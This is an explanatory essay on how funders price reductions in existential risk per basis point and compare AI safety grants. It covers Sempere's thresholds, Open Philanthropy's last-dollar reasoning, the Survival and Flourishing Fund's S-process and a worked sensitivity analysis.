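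The value of reducing risk also depends on how many people will live in the future. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill estimated how many people a region could support, while demographers predict how many children people will have. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In that case, a basis point of risk reduction would save at most about 3 million future lives, even if humanity faced no other risk. Their projection spans many centuries and could easily be wrong. It also leaves out digital minds, which some longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) expect to make up most of the population.

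Even if humanity settles space, the value of preventing extinction now depends on how high the risk is later. Christian Tarsney, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, compared spending $1 million on global health with spending it on preventing extinction, assuming that humanity would eventually spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction did more good as long as the later risk stayed below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumed that settlers would spend a thousand years building up each new planet before moving on to the next. That change alone lowered the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

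### If the danger passes

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay constant. Toby Ord and others argue that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, often called the "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a permanently low level. Getting through this century would then be worth *v* divided by the later, lower risk:

> value of the cut = *f* × *v* × (risk this century ÷ risk in each later century)

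If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, halving this century's risk is worth 100 centuries, instead of the half century it would be worth if the risk stayed at 20%. As the later risk approaches zero, the value rises toward Bostrom's enormous figures.

Ajeya Cotra relied on this reply when she explained Open Philanthropy's thinking in a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She considered it an important part of the longtermist case that a technologically mature civilisation could spread through space and defend itself well enough to face very little risk of extinction. If people stayed on Earth under conditions much like today's, Open Philanthropy was not convinced that there would be enough future generations to make existential risk its top priority. Cotra and Thorstad therefore agreed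 about how the calculation works, and the remaining question is whether the risk will fall, how far, and how soon.

That forecast can dominate the result even if the funder thinks it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Eliminating this century's risk is worth 200 centuries in the first case and one in the second, for an expected value of about 21 centuries. Almost all of that value comes from the first case. Most of the additional value disappears if the risk stays at 20% for another nine centuries before it falls, because humanity then has only a 13% chance of reaching the safe period.

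### Three questions about one price

Sempere thinks that discussions of funding bars have mixed up three questions. The first is how much averting a catastrophe would be worth, at whatever value people place on a life. The second is how cheap risk reduction has to be to do more good than the best global health charities. The third is how much risk reduction actually costs a funder.

He illustrates the difference with headphones. Good ones improve his mood and productivity so much that he once valued them at $6,000 to $100,000, and he would pay $6,000 if he had no alternative. But shops sell excellent headphones for under $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake. In the same way, removing a basis point of risk may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a funder shouldn't pay $1 billion for that when another grant would remove the same risk for $50 million. Sempere suspects that confusing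 what something is worth with what to pay for it has led people to overvalue longtermist projects.

The figures of $340 billion and $165 billion could help a government decide whether to act at all, but they are of little use to a philanthropist with a fixed budget and better alternatives.

To compare risk reduction with global health, Sempere assumes that saving a life costs $5,000. Multiplying this by the number of lives that a basis point of risk reduction saves in expectation gives the price per basis point at which the two are equally cost-effective.

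| Whom the donor counts | Lives per basis point | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 800,000 | $4 billion |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk in every century | 5 million | $25 billion |
| Future people too, with a 1% risk in every century | 100 million | $500 billion |
| 10¹⁴ future people, with no later risk | 10 billion | $50 trillion |

One respondent to a 2021 forum question about these prices answered $3.5 billion, which is the first row's figure for a population of 7 billion. Sempere answered more than $70 billion at the time, because he valued each year of a person's life at $5,000 and discounted future years by 5% a year, while the other respondent valued the whole life at $5,000.

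The table suggests that future people matter less to the choice than the philosophical argument implies. At Sempere's median of $27 million per basis point of risk reduction, AI safety research saves people alive today for about $34 each, so a donor who counts only those people should still prefer it to malaria nets. Counting future people changes the decision only if a basis point costs more than about $4 billion. A funder who doubts the $27 million figure therefore has much more reason to check it than to estimate how many people will live in the future.

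The commenter who calculated the $165 billion also said the price will rise. They guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, but expected funders to spend at least tens of billions over the coming decades, by which point another dollar might do 10 to 100 times less good. Someone who cares only about people alive today could then reasonably prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. If Sempere's median rose 10 to 100 times, it would be between $270 million and $2.7 billion, closer to the break-even point but still below it.

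Sempere's last question is the relevant one for a funder choosing between AI safety grants, and the answer depends on the funder's budget. Suppose a funder has $700 million and finds these opportunities:

| Available grants | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| $200 million | $5 million |
| $500 million | $20 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million |

The money covers the first two groups, so the funding bar is $20 million per basis point. The bar would be the same whether the funder thought a basis point was worth $4 billion or $50 trillion. If another donor paid for the whole first group, the funder would have $200 million left for the third group, and its bar would loosen to $100 million per basis point. New money in the field can therefore change which grants are worth making even if nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

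### The last dollar

Open Philanthropy's version of this budget problem covered decades. Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes, so the foundation can't spend the same dollar both this year and later. If it funds its best opportunities first, the last dollar it spends will do the least good. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said the foundation should therefore fund everything that does more good than the last dollar would and save the remaining money.

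To apply the rule, Open Philanthropy had to estimate what its last dollar would achieve. In global health, the obvious candidate was GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people and could absorb the foundation's entire fortune without its results getting much worse. Cotra looked for an equally scalable way to reduce existential risk. AI safety was too small a field at the time to absorb that much money, so she chose research on responding faster to new pathogens. The money would pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, rapid detection and large stockpiles. Developing and starting to distribute a vaccine or antiviral took several months to a year, and she thought heavy spending might shorten this to between a few weeks and a month.

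Her estimate assumed that the world would eventually develop these abilities anyway. Open Philanthropy's money would bring them forward by several months or a year and so remove part of the pandemic risk during that time. The cost came to $200 trillion per world saved:

> $200 trillion ÷ 10,000 basis points = $20 billion per basis point

Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, a 1 in 30 chance over a century, works out to about 3.3 basis points a year. If faster responses removed a tenth of that risk, getting them a year early would remove a third of a basis point. At $20 billion per basis point, a funder could spend up to about $7 billion on the program.

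Cotra thought $200 trillion was quite good value because it is less than two years of world output. She also meant the estimate to be conservative, as a lower bound on how much good the last dollar would do and therefore an upper bound on the price of a basis point. Open Philanthropy expected to spread its money over several areas and believed that AI grants were more cost-effective than the estimate. The estimate did not change how fast it planned to spend, because its immediate problem was finding enough good grantees.

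Open Philanthropy divided its money between worldviews, so it mattered whether the longtermist side could make good use of the foundation's whole budget. The estimate was meant to show this, and the answer is yes only for people who care about future generations. At $20 billion per basis point, saving one person alive today costs $25,000, five times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. Counting future people as well, and assuming a constant 20% risk per century, lowers the cost to $4,000 per life, slightly better than nets.

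Other people have used the $20 billion figure as though it were Open Philanthropy's actual bar. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* lists it in a table of funding bars as 0.05 basis points per $1 billion. Sempere added a note to his own list warning that the figure seems to be an answer to whether the spending would beat global health. A funder could accept that spending $20 billion to reduce risk by a basis point beats spending it on global health, and still expect to buy the same reduction for much less.

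Cotra had already started on an estimate closer to what Open Philanthropy would need for AI. In *AMA*, Cotra (2021) told forum readers that she was studying how AI could cause a catastrophe and how much risk the last longtermist dollar might remove. She now imagined ten programs that would each take a tenth of the money, rather than one huge program. She expected the best opportunities to come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Before then, funders would have to guess what the technology would look like, and later grants might add little to a field that already had plenty of money. On that view, a funder should not follow Open Philanthropy's global health model, which recommended spending a constant share of capital each year.

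### Published funding bars

The most frequently cited bar comes from Linch Zhang, the researcher who asked the 2021 forum question. He was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point if the estimate behind the grant was solid, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the grant was urgent. He leaned against funding a project at $1 billion per basis point but would support early research on it, and he opposed funding projects at well above $10 billion per basis point.

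Zhang started from one project, which he did not name. Opinion on whether to fund it had shifted from no to yes within a few years despite little new evidence, so he assumed it was close to the funding bar. He then adjusted for the chance that he was too optimistic about the project and for money that might enter the field later. In September 2022 he added a warning that the figures were off-the-cuff and that he worried about people basing further research or large decisions on them. He thought there were more reasons to raise the price than to lower it, but also that overspending does more damage than underspending.

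He had good reason to worry, since according to Sempere, Thomas Kwa worked backwards from Zhang's figure in an unpublished document that put prices on a wide range of work in effective altruism. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* collected funding bars and found a median equivalent to about $460 million per basis point. These bars may not be independent judgments, because most of those who answered Zhang's question could read his answer first.

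Another respondent got $34 million to $340 million per basis point by a method they called wrong. They expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants, and calculated what a basis point would have to cost for that to be true. The result is the same expectation in different units, so it provides no evidence for it.

Sempere proposed three thresholds to avoid relying on gut feelings. For the most demanding one, he imagined that all existential risk funders spent all their money and thereby eliminated the risk, which he thought would be a good outcome. He estimated that these funders had $3 billion to $15 billion in total and that the total existential risk over roughly the next century was 7% to 30%. Dividing the money by the risk gives an average of about $5.4 million per basis point. He thinks funders should be eager to make any grant that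 reduces risk for less than that.

The $5.4 million figure is based on a budget and does not show that anyone can reduce risk at that price. It also needs regular updating, because Sempere based the range mainly on Open Philanthropy having about $10 billion, some of which it would spend on other causes. If the available money doubled and the risk stayed the same, the threshold would double. The OpenAI Foundation's arrival alone could change it substantially, depending on how much of its stake the foundation eventually spends on safety.

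Sempere's middle threshold is technical AI safety research, at the previous section's median of $27 million per basis point. If a project costs more than that per basis point, a funder could do better by paying for more technical research, as long as the field can absorb the money. Sempere warns that one new billionaire could fund all the plausible technical research, after which the comparison would no longer apply.

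His weakest threshold is meant for rejecting projects quickly. It imagines the largest effort humanity could make against a threat like AI, a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives:

> 32 million people × 16 years × $63,000 = about $32 trillion

If this reduced the risk from 100% to zero, each of the 10,000 basis points would cost about $3 billion. Sempere treats a higher price as a sign of gross inefficiency, because at that price the whole world could not afford to eliminate the risk. He admits that a limit on what humanity can spend does not strictly imply a limit on what a small donor should pay.

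The $3 billion figure also assumes that doom is certain without the project. If the risk is 10%, the same project can remove only 1,000 basis points, at $32 billion each. Cotra's pandemic program fails the threshold at $3 billion but passes at $32 billion. A funder that uses this test to reject projects should first adjust the threshold to its own estimate of the risk.

The table lists the main figures beside the questions they answer. The Rethink Priorities range is the corrected one from the previous section. It is for an illustrative project and is not a proposed funding bar.

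| Figure | Price per basis point | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Americans, at Jones's $10 million per life | $340 billion | What is it worth? |
| US government cost-benefit limit | $165 billion | What is it worth? |
| Sempere's 2021 answer | over $70 billion | What would beat global health? |
| Cotra's pandemic program | $20 billion | Could a very large budget still do good? |
| People alive today, at $5,000 per life | $4 billion | What would beat global health? |
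| Sempere's weakest threshold | $3 billion | Is the project grossly inefficient? |
| Zhang's bar | $100 million to $1 billion | What should funders pay now? |
| Rethink Priorities' default project | $133 million to $333 million | What might a large project cost? |
| Sempere's technical research threshold | $27 million | Is there something better to fund? |
| Sempere's most demanding threshold | $5.4 million | Is this an exceptional grant? |

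The bars that address a funder's own choice still differ by a factor of almost 200, from $5.4 million to $1 billion. The worked grant, at about $7 million per basis point, would meet all of them except the strictest. But Sempere's range for technical research, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, covers every bar, so someone who took it seriously could not say whether typical safety research was an exceptional bargain or too expensive to fund. The bars are more useful for judging extreme estimates. They would rule out a project whose most optimistic estimate is above $3 billion, and they suggest that a claimed cost of $50,000 probably leaves something out, since it is about a hundredth of the strictest bar.

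A funder can also avoid naming a price by asking whether a grant would do more good than giving the same money to another fund. Sempere first planned to use the Long-Term Future Fund as his benchmark, but decided against it. The fund spent only about an hour on each grant, its returns fell quickly as it received more money, and he thought the value of its grants might vary a hundredfold between years. The benchmark also risked circularity, because funders who defer to one another may all reject a project, each assuming the others know something bad about it. A bar tied to the fund would in any case have needed replacing when the fund closed.

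## Choosing between individual projects

Few funders compare each application with a price per basis point of risk reduction. Most rely on staff or outside reviewers who know the field. These people tend to rate projects relative to one another, for example by scoring them out of five or judging which one most deserves the next dollar.

### Calculations at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy's global health staff come closest to using the formula in the first section. Their *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives simplified calculations for four real grants. Most global health grants must meet a bar of slightly over 2,000x, which means each dollar must do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. Staff value a year of healthy life at $100,000.

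One grant paid for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an additional treatment for tuberculosis.

| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Patients in treatment by the time the final trial ends | 5.5 million |
| Share who would take the drug | 60% |
| Fall in their death rate | 0.6 percentage points |
| Deaths prevented each year | about 19,900 |
| Healthy years gained per death prevented | 27 |
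| Value of having the drug one year earlier | $54 billion |
| Chance that the trials succeed | 40% |
| Cost of all the trials and the rollout | $7 million |

> $54 billion × 40% ÷ $7 million = about 3,000x

More than a year later, staff thought they should have put the chance of success at 30% and assumed that the grant would bring the drug forward by three years instead of one. They would also have allowed ten more years for doctors to adopt it, by which time fewer people would have tuberculosis. If cases kept falling by 2% a year, as the original calculation assumed, these changes would raise the return to about 5,700x.

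Staff treat the result as one consideration alongside the applicant's leadership, track record and any benefits that are hard to quantify. They also distrust calculations for indirect work. A charity that raises money for other charities has to raise about $2 for every $1 it spends, partly because a simple model counts other people's work as the charity's own. Much AI safety money goes to similarly indirect work, such as training people who may later do useful research.

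Open Philanthropy's AI teams have not published a comparable set of worked grants. The nearest thing to an explanation is a reply that Claire Zabel gave in a personal capacity to Trazzi (2025). *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* had asked for public estimates of how much different AI safety charities reduce AI risk. Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, thought such estimates would go out of date quickly, because a research area can fall out of fashion within a few years and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. She also thought that few donors would act on the estimates, and that comparisons with GiveWell's charities depend on difficult philosophical questions.

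These are good reasons not to maintain a public ranking, but weaker reasons not to make an estimate on the day of a decision, when the estimate is still current. Neel Nanda, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, suggested stating a set of assumptions and estimating what another million dollars would achieve if they were true.

The application process involves few visible calculations. For technical research, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* asked applicants in 2025 for a 300-word expression of interest and invited the strongest to write full proposals. For AI governance, the published criteria include the applicant's track record and judgment, awareness of what could go wrong, and whether the budget makes sense for the plan. Staff weigh these "holistically", with no fixed number of points for each.

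Views about what kind of work succeeds can also settle a decision. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. A grant officer who agrees will tend to prefer a quiet policy team to a publicity campaign, regardless of what each would cost per basis point of risk reduced.

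*Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?* criticized Open Philanthropy in February 2024 for spending $828 million on catastrophic risks without publishing a detailed model of how large they were. It called for a model like Davidson's model of AI progress that would give the probability of losing a given share of the population or of economic output in a year. When a commenter pointed to Carlsmith's report, the author replied that Carlsmith had guessed his probabilities directly. The author assumed that Open Philanthropy had simple, unpublished models.

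A more detailed model would still need guesses, but about smaller questions that might be easier to check. It would help most with dividing money between AI and pandemics. A grant officer choosing between two AI grants needs to know what each would change, and a model of total risk does not estimate that.

### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy uses "hits-based giving" instead of relying on a calculation for every grant. Karnofsky described this approach in a 2016 essay, arguing that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good a foundation does, much as a few companies account for most of a venture capitalist's profits. He was willing to fund projects with more than a 90% chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. His examples of successes included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's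 funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill.

Suppose a funder can make 20 grants that each have a 5% chance of removing one basis point of risk and otherwise do nothing. Together they remove one basis point in expectation. Twenty safer grants, each with a 60% chance of removing 0.02 basis points, would remove 0.24 basis points in expectation. The risky grants have about four times the expected benefit, but all of them could fail, with a probability of 36%.

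This is still expected value reasoning, but the grant officer may never write the estimate down. The officer is supposed to know the field's research, people and other funders well, and to ask how much good a project would do if it went very well. Karnofsky wanted the person who knew most about a grant to have the most influence over it, because unusual projects are rarely approved when many less informed people have to agree. He did not require strong evidence, expert approval or a full written justification.

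This approach makes it hard to tell whether an officer is any good. If a second officer's grants had only a 1% chance of success each, 20 failures in a row would be 82% likely, compared with 36% for the first officer. A run of failures is therefore only weak evidence of bad judgment. In AI safety, funders may not be able to recognise a hit. The officers who know a field best are also likely to have friends among the applicants, and Karnofsky accepted that relying on these officers would bring some conflicts of interest.

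### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does far more arithmetic, but nobody involved has to estimate the risk of catastrophe. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a Speculation Grant, which is a quick award from one of the fund's trusted advisers. The process then works as follows:

1. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. In an earlier version of the software, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would become useless, and how the curve bent in between.
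2. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs.
4. An algorithm takes turns between recommenders, as Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains. On each turn, it gives a small sum to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good, counting what everyone has already given.

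In a small example, recommenders Ana and Ben each direct $100,000, and the applicants are a research lab and a documentary film. Both rate the lab's first dollar at 10, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. Ana thinks the film is worthless. Ben rates its first dollar at 6, with the value falling steadily to zero at $120,000.

| Stage | Lab | Film |
|---|---|---|
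| Both fund the lab until its next dollar is worth 6 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Ana gives her remaining $60,000 to the lab | $60,000 | $0 |
| Ben gives his remaining $60,000 to the film | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total | $140,000 | $60,000 |

Ben stops funding the lab partly because Ana's money has made further funding less useful. If the two had averaged their curves and spent the $200,000 together, the film would have received $40,000. If the funder had trusted Ana more and given her $150,000 and three turns for each of Ben's, the film would have received $30,000. When the two take turns, Ana gains nothing by multiplying all her ratings by a thousand, because only her comparisons between applicants matter. In a simple average, doing so would leave the film with almost nothing.

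One enthusiastic recommender can therefore get a project funded even if everyone else dislikes it. To give some weight to the average view, the fund also runs a simulated recommender that uses the mean of everyone's curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), this recommender accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended that year.

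The real recommenders worked in three groups, and some large grants came almost entirely from one of them. The three people in the "Freedom Track" accounted for $1.56 million of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The six in the "Main Track" accounted for only $46,000, which may not reflect a low opinion of MIRI. Two of them, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, help run it, and the conflict-of-interest rules of an earlier round would have barred them from funding it. The others may have given less because MIRI was already getting enough from the Freedom Track.

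Applicants can also benefit from the curves by asking for more. Suppose two applicants have equally valuable first dollars, but one asks for $200,000 and the other for $1 million. If a recommender draws a straight line from the value of the first dollar down to zero at the amount requested, then after $100,000 the first applicant's next dollar has lost half its value, while the second's has lost only a tenth. A recommender from an earlier $9.6 million round described this problem and said there had been so much money that the decision was mostly whether an applicant was good enough.

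In 2026 Oliver Habryka, whose team had helped develop the software, opened a similar system to any donor giving at least $100,000 a year. He planned a first round of about $20 million, including up to $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Donors who like the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if two donors have equal budgets and one would fund a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 equally and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000, so they pay $50,000 and $100,000 in total.

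Habryka estimated that a donor would need two or three hours to take part through an evaluator they already trusted, about ten to choose an evaluator, and fifty to assess projects directly. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. This rewards persuasiveness as well as careful work, and a donor who spends only a few hours on the round may struggle to tell the two apart.

### Scores, predictions and regrants

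At the Long-Term Future Fund, one fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average score met a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for most of the fund's history and later rose to 2.9.

A project scored 5, 1 and 1 has an average of 2.3, so it would have passed a funding threshold of 2.0 but failed one of 2.9. Under the S-process, its one strong supporter could have funded it alone. Averaging protects a fund from one person's mistake, but it also makes the fund more likely to miss the unusual projects that hits-based giving is meant to find.

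The managers had no common list of criteria for scoring. In its early years the fund published written reasons for its grants, and Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) says the length of these explanations depended partly on how much time each manager had. One grant in that round gave someone $23,000 to spend a year improving their technical skills. A reader could judge whether the explanation made sense, but could not tell how a score of 3 for that grant compared with a 3 for a policy project.

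Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates. In the discussion that Trazzi started, an employee said that Longview looks for the best use of the next dollar across technical research, policy and training, with methods somewhat different from GiveWell's. In its reports to donors, Longview also predicts what a grant will achieve and how likely each result is. These predictions are more useful for checking Longview's judgment than an estimate in basis points, because someone can check in two years whether a grantee hired the staff or published the research it promised.

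For small donors, Longview runs a pooled fund that received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. Its grantmakers look into budgets, track records and the chance that someone else would fund the project, so donors don't have to. Neither Longview nor Open Philanthropy regularly publishes its estimates. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, suggested that they have little reason to, because they will get funding either way and because published criticism can cause trouble in a field where most people know each other.

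In regranting, a funder chooses a person instead of individual projects, gives them a budget and lets them choose the grants, often within days. Manifund runs a public regranting programme, and donors on Habryka's platform can set up their own. If a regrantor there gives a project $10,000 and the next full round also funds it, the first $10,000 from that round goes back into the regrantor's budget. This lets regrantors keep making grants when later evaluators agree with their choices.

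The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants give a rough idea of how often quick and slow decisions agree. In the 2025 round, advisers had already paid out about $6.7 million to organisations that the recommenders went on to support. Only $590,000 of this exceeded the final recommendations, and all of that excess went to seven organisations whose recommendations were smaller than their Speculation Grants. The comparison makes the advisers look better than it should because it leaves out any organisations that won a Speculation Grant and then got nothing from the recommenders.

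### Comparing nine grants

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six friends and colleagues with some knowledge of AI safety to value the same grants, to see how much they would agree. The grants were all nine AI grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018, worth about $4.1 million altogether. The largest was $1.145 million for safety research at UC Berkeley. The smaller ones included scholarships for two researchers, which Open Philanthropy estimated would cost about $159,000 over two years.

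The participants estimated how much good each grant had done compared with the others, counting only good that would not have happened without the grant. They first compared grants in pairs using an app. They then sorted the grants into groups, compared each with a reference grant in its group, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess. About a month later, most of them discussed the grants for an hour and gave final estimates. Some did this by dividing about 100 points among the grants.

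Five participants completed both of the first two methods, giving a 90% range for each grant each time. In 19 of 45 cases (42%), a person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, so at least one of them must have been wrong. If the ranges had deserved 90% confidence, each would have missed the true value only a tenth of the time, and at most 20% of the pairs should have failed to overlap. The participants were much less sure than their ranges implied, unless they understood the question differently the second time.

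Most of them thought that one grant accounted for much of the total value and that several were nearly worthless. Before the discussion, one participant gave 71% of the value to a $430,000 grant for research on AI politics at Oxford, which supported the group now called GovAI. After it, the six ranges for that grant all overlapped:

| Participant | Final range for the Oxford grant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1,000 |
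| 2 | 48 to 90 |
| 3 | −16 to 54 |
| 4 | 41 to 124 |
| 5 | 23 to 233 |
| 6 | 20 to 180 |

Sempere called the final estimates mostly concordant, but some of the ranges were so wide that they could easily overlap. One person's range spanned a factor of 10,000, and another's included the possibility that the grant did harm. Sempere thought the agreement was weak evidence of accuracy, since people could have learned from each other or given in to social pressure.

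Sempere also admitted that he might have anchored the participants by giving them a briefing on the grants that included some of his own opinions. Some participants complained and said they had relied on the original sources, while others found the opinions useful. Sempere was not very worried, because he thought anchoring on an accurate opinion does little harm. A commenter replied that Sempere would naturally consider his own opinions accurate. The briefing makes it difficult to treat the six sets of estimates as independent.

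The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant. For important decisions, Sempere recommended spelling out how a grant would reduce the risk. He tried this for GovAI by multiplying a 12% chance of AGI by 2030, a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it, and a five-percentage-point improvement in the chance of a good outcome. He reported a result of 8.1 basis points, but the product is about 16. He then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported 52 basis points, but those ranges give an average of about 6.

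These mistakes support his case for explicit models in one way, because readers can find them by redoing the arithmetic, which they can't do for a participant's figure of 71%. A commenter also pointed out that the calculation omits what may be GovAI's main benefit, bringing people into the field.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* took a similar approach with a larger group. Fifty people with experience in AI safety compared the value of various achievements with that of one additional technical researcher from a programme like MATS. The median respondent thought one such researcher was as valuable as giving a good grantmaker $125,000. A commenter estimated that adding a person to MATS cost $20,000 to $25,000, which would make expanding it an excellent use of money. Others objected that the extra person would probably be weaker than the typical graduate in the survey question,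 and that someone had to pay for the training that made them good enough to get in.

The respondents also valued a five-point improvement in US government AI policy at about $8.1 million. One commenter thought this was far too low for a government that can make binding rules for the leading AI companies. Another replied that influential think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million, so perhaps $8 million could buy such an improvement. The first commenter was talking about what better policy is worth and the second about what it costs, and the survey question did not separate the two.

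### Can outside donors do two to five times better?

In October 2025, a month before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy told potential donors that it could typically recommend AI safety grants "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal ones. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives four reasons but no calculation:

- Good Ventures chooses not to fund some promising work, including some conservative policy groups.
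- Policy groups benefit from having donors who suit their political and local setting.
- Other donors can correct the foundation's mistakes, such as its slowness to expand technical safety funding.
- The whole field has too little money.

The last reason does not support the ratio, because if the field is short of money, Good Ventures' own next grant is also more valuable. The first reason is stronger. A donor willing to fund a group that Good Ventures avoids can choose from that group's best opportunities, while Good Ventures has already funded the best of the opportunities it will consider.

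The second reason also comes with a possible multiplier. Some grantees want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, so each dollar from someone else can allow them to accept about one more dollar from the foundation. This does not automatically double the donor's impact, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar elsewhere. Let *v* be the value of a dollar to the grantee, where a dollar spent on Good Ventures' marginal grant is worth 1. The donor's dollar adds *v*, and moving the foundation's dollar adds *v* − 1:

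> value of the donor's dollar = *v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1

If the grantee is only as good as the marginal grant, the match adds nothing. If it is 1.5 times as good, the donor's dollar is worth $2, and if it is three times as good, $5. A claim of "2-5x" could therefore be true with fairly modest differences between grantees, but only where the match happens.

To check the claim, someone would need lists of what the foundation recommended to outside donors and of the last grants Good Ventures approved in the same period. They would also need to know what the grantees would have raised anyway, and whether Good Ventures gave more after the outside money arrived. Independent reviewers could then value the grants without knowing which set each one came from. At the pace of Sempere's experiment, valuing twenty grants would take about 50 to 100 hours. His results suggest that the reviewers could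 not reliably detect a twofold difference between two individual grants, but averaging over many grants might reveal one.

Even an accurate figure for 2025 could be out of date. New donors have since entered the field and may have funded the best opportunities that Good Ventures leaves open, which would lower the ratio. Coefficient Giving expects to more than double its AI safety spending from 2025 to 2026, which should make its marginal grant less valuable and so raise the ratio. The claim covers only grants that the foundation's staff recommend, so it is of little use for judging grants that donors choose on their own.

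### What older foundations do

Critics outside the main funders have asked why those funders do not adopt more practices from ordinary philanthropy. The most detailed complaint came in 2025 from the head of a Washington advocacy group that Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund had all declined to support. He looked at the public profiles of grantmaking staff at five AI safety funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation.

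He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where federal rules required written criteria. Applicants knew the goals, budget and scoring rules in advance. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges scored the qualities that couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the results. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy rejected his own group, it mentioned a high bar and doubts about the group's political skill, but gave no scores and didn't say how far short the group had fallen.

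One grantmaker told him that published targets would encourage applicants to chase them. For example, if meetings with congressional staff earned points, lobbyists could arrange hundreds of useless ones. He replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and that an officer could overrule the total if they wrote down why.

His obvious interest in the matter does not make the criticism wrong. The harder problem is that AI safety funders disagree about whether a meeting in Congress or a research paper reduces the risk at all, whereas a homelessness agency knows that an apartment is good for someone without a home. Somebody would still have to decide how many points a meeting or a paper was worth, which is much the same judgment as deciding which grant removes more risk. A points system also favours applicants who do reasonably well on everything, which conflicts with hits-based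 giving.

Written criteria could make decisions more consistent, and a funder could test this cheaply. Two officers would separately score the same 100 applications, using their usual methods for the first fifty and a shared list of criteria for the rest. If their scores were much closer with the list, using it would make an applicant's chances depend less on which officer read the proposal.

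## Testing how far a decision depends on its inputs

The $1 million grant in the worked example reduces risk at a cost of about $7 million per basis point if three invented inputs are right: a 10% risk of catastrophe, a field that spends $200 million a year, and a 2% cut in the risk for each doubling of that spending. Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see whether the recommended decision changes. In the simplest version, the analyst changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

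| Change to the example | Price per basis point | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7 million | $9 |
| The field spends $1 billion a year | $35 million | $43 |
| The risk is 1% | $69 million | $87 |
| A doubling removes 0.2% of the risk | $69 million | $87 |
| All three changes | $3.5 billion | $4,300 |

The last column counts only people alive today. Enlarging the field raises the price fivefold, each of the other two changes raises it tenfold, and all three together raise it about 500-fold.

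The choice between AI projects is very sensitive to these inputs. Suppose the funder could instead pay for technical safety research at Sempere's median of $27 million per basis point. Under the initial inputs, the grant is almost four times as cost-effective as the research, but it becomes less cost-effective if doubling spending removes less than about 0.5% of the risk. Nobody can estimate the effect of a doubling that precisely, so the funder has no firm reason to prefer either project.

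The probability of catastrophe matters less to this choice than it appears to from the table. If the risk is 1% instead of 10%, every project that removes a given share of it costs ten times as much per basis point of risk removed, but the projects' ranking stays the same. The probability matters when the alternative addresses a different risk. A pandemic grant that costs $50 million per basis point is less cost-effective than the AI grant if the AI risk is 10%, but more cost-effective if it is 1%.

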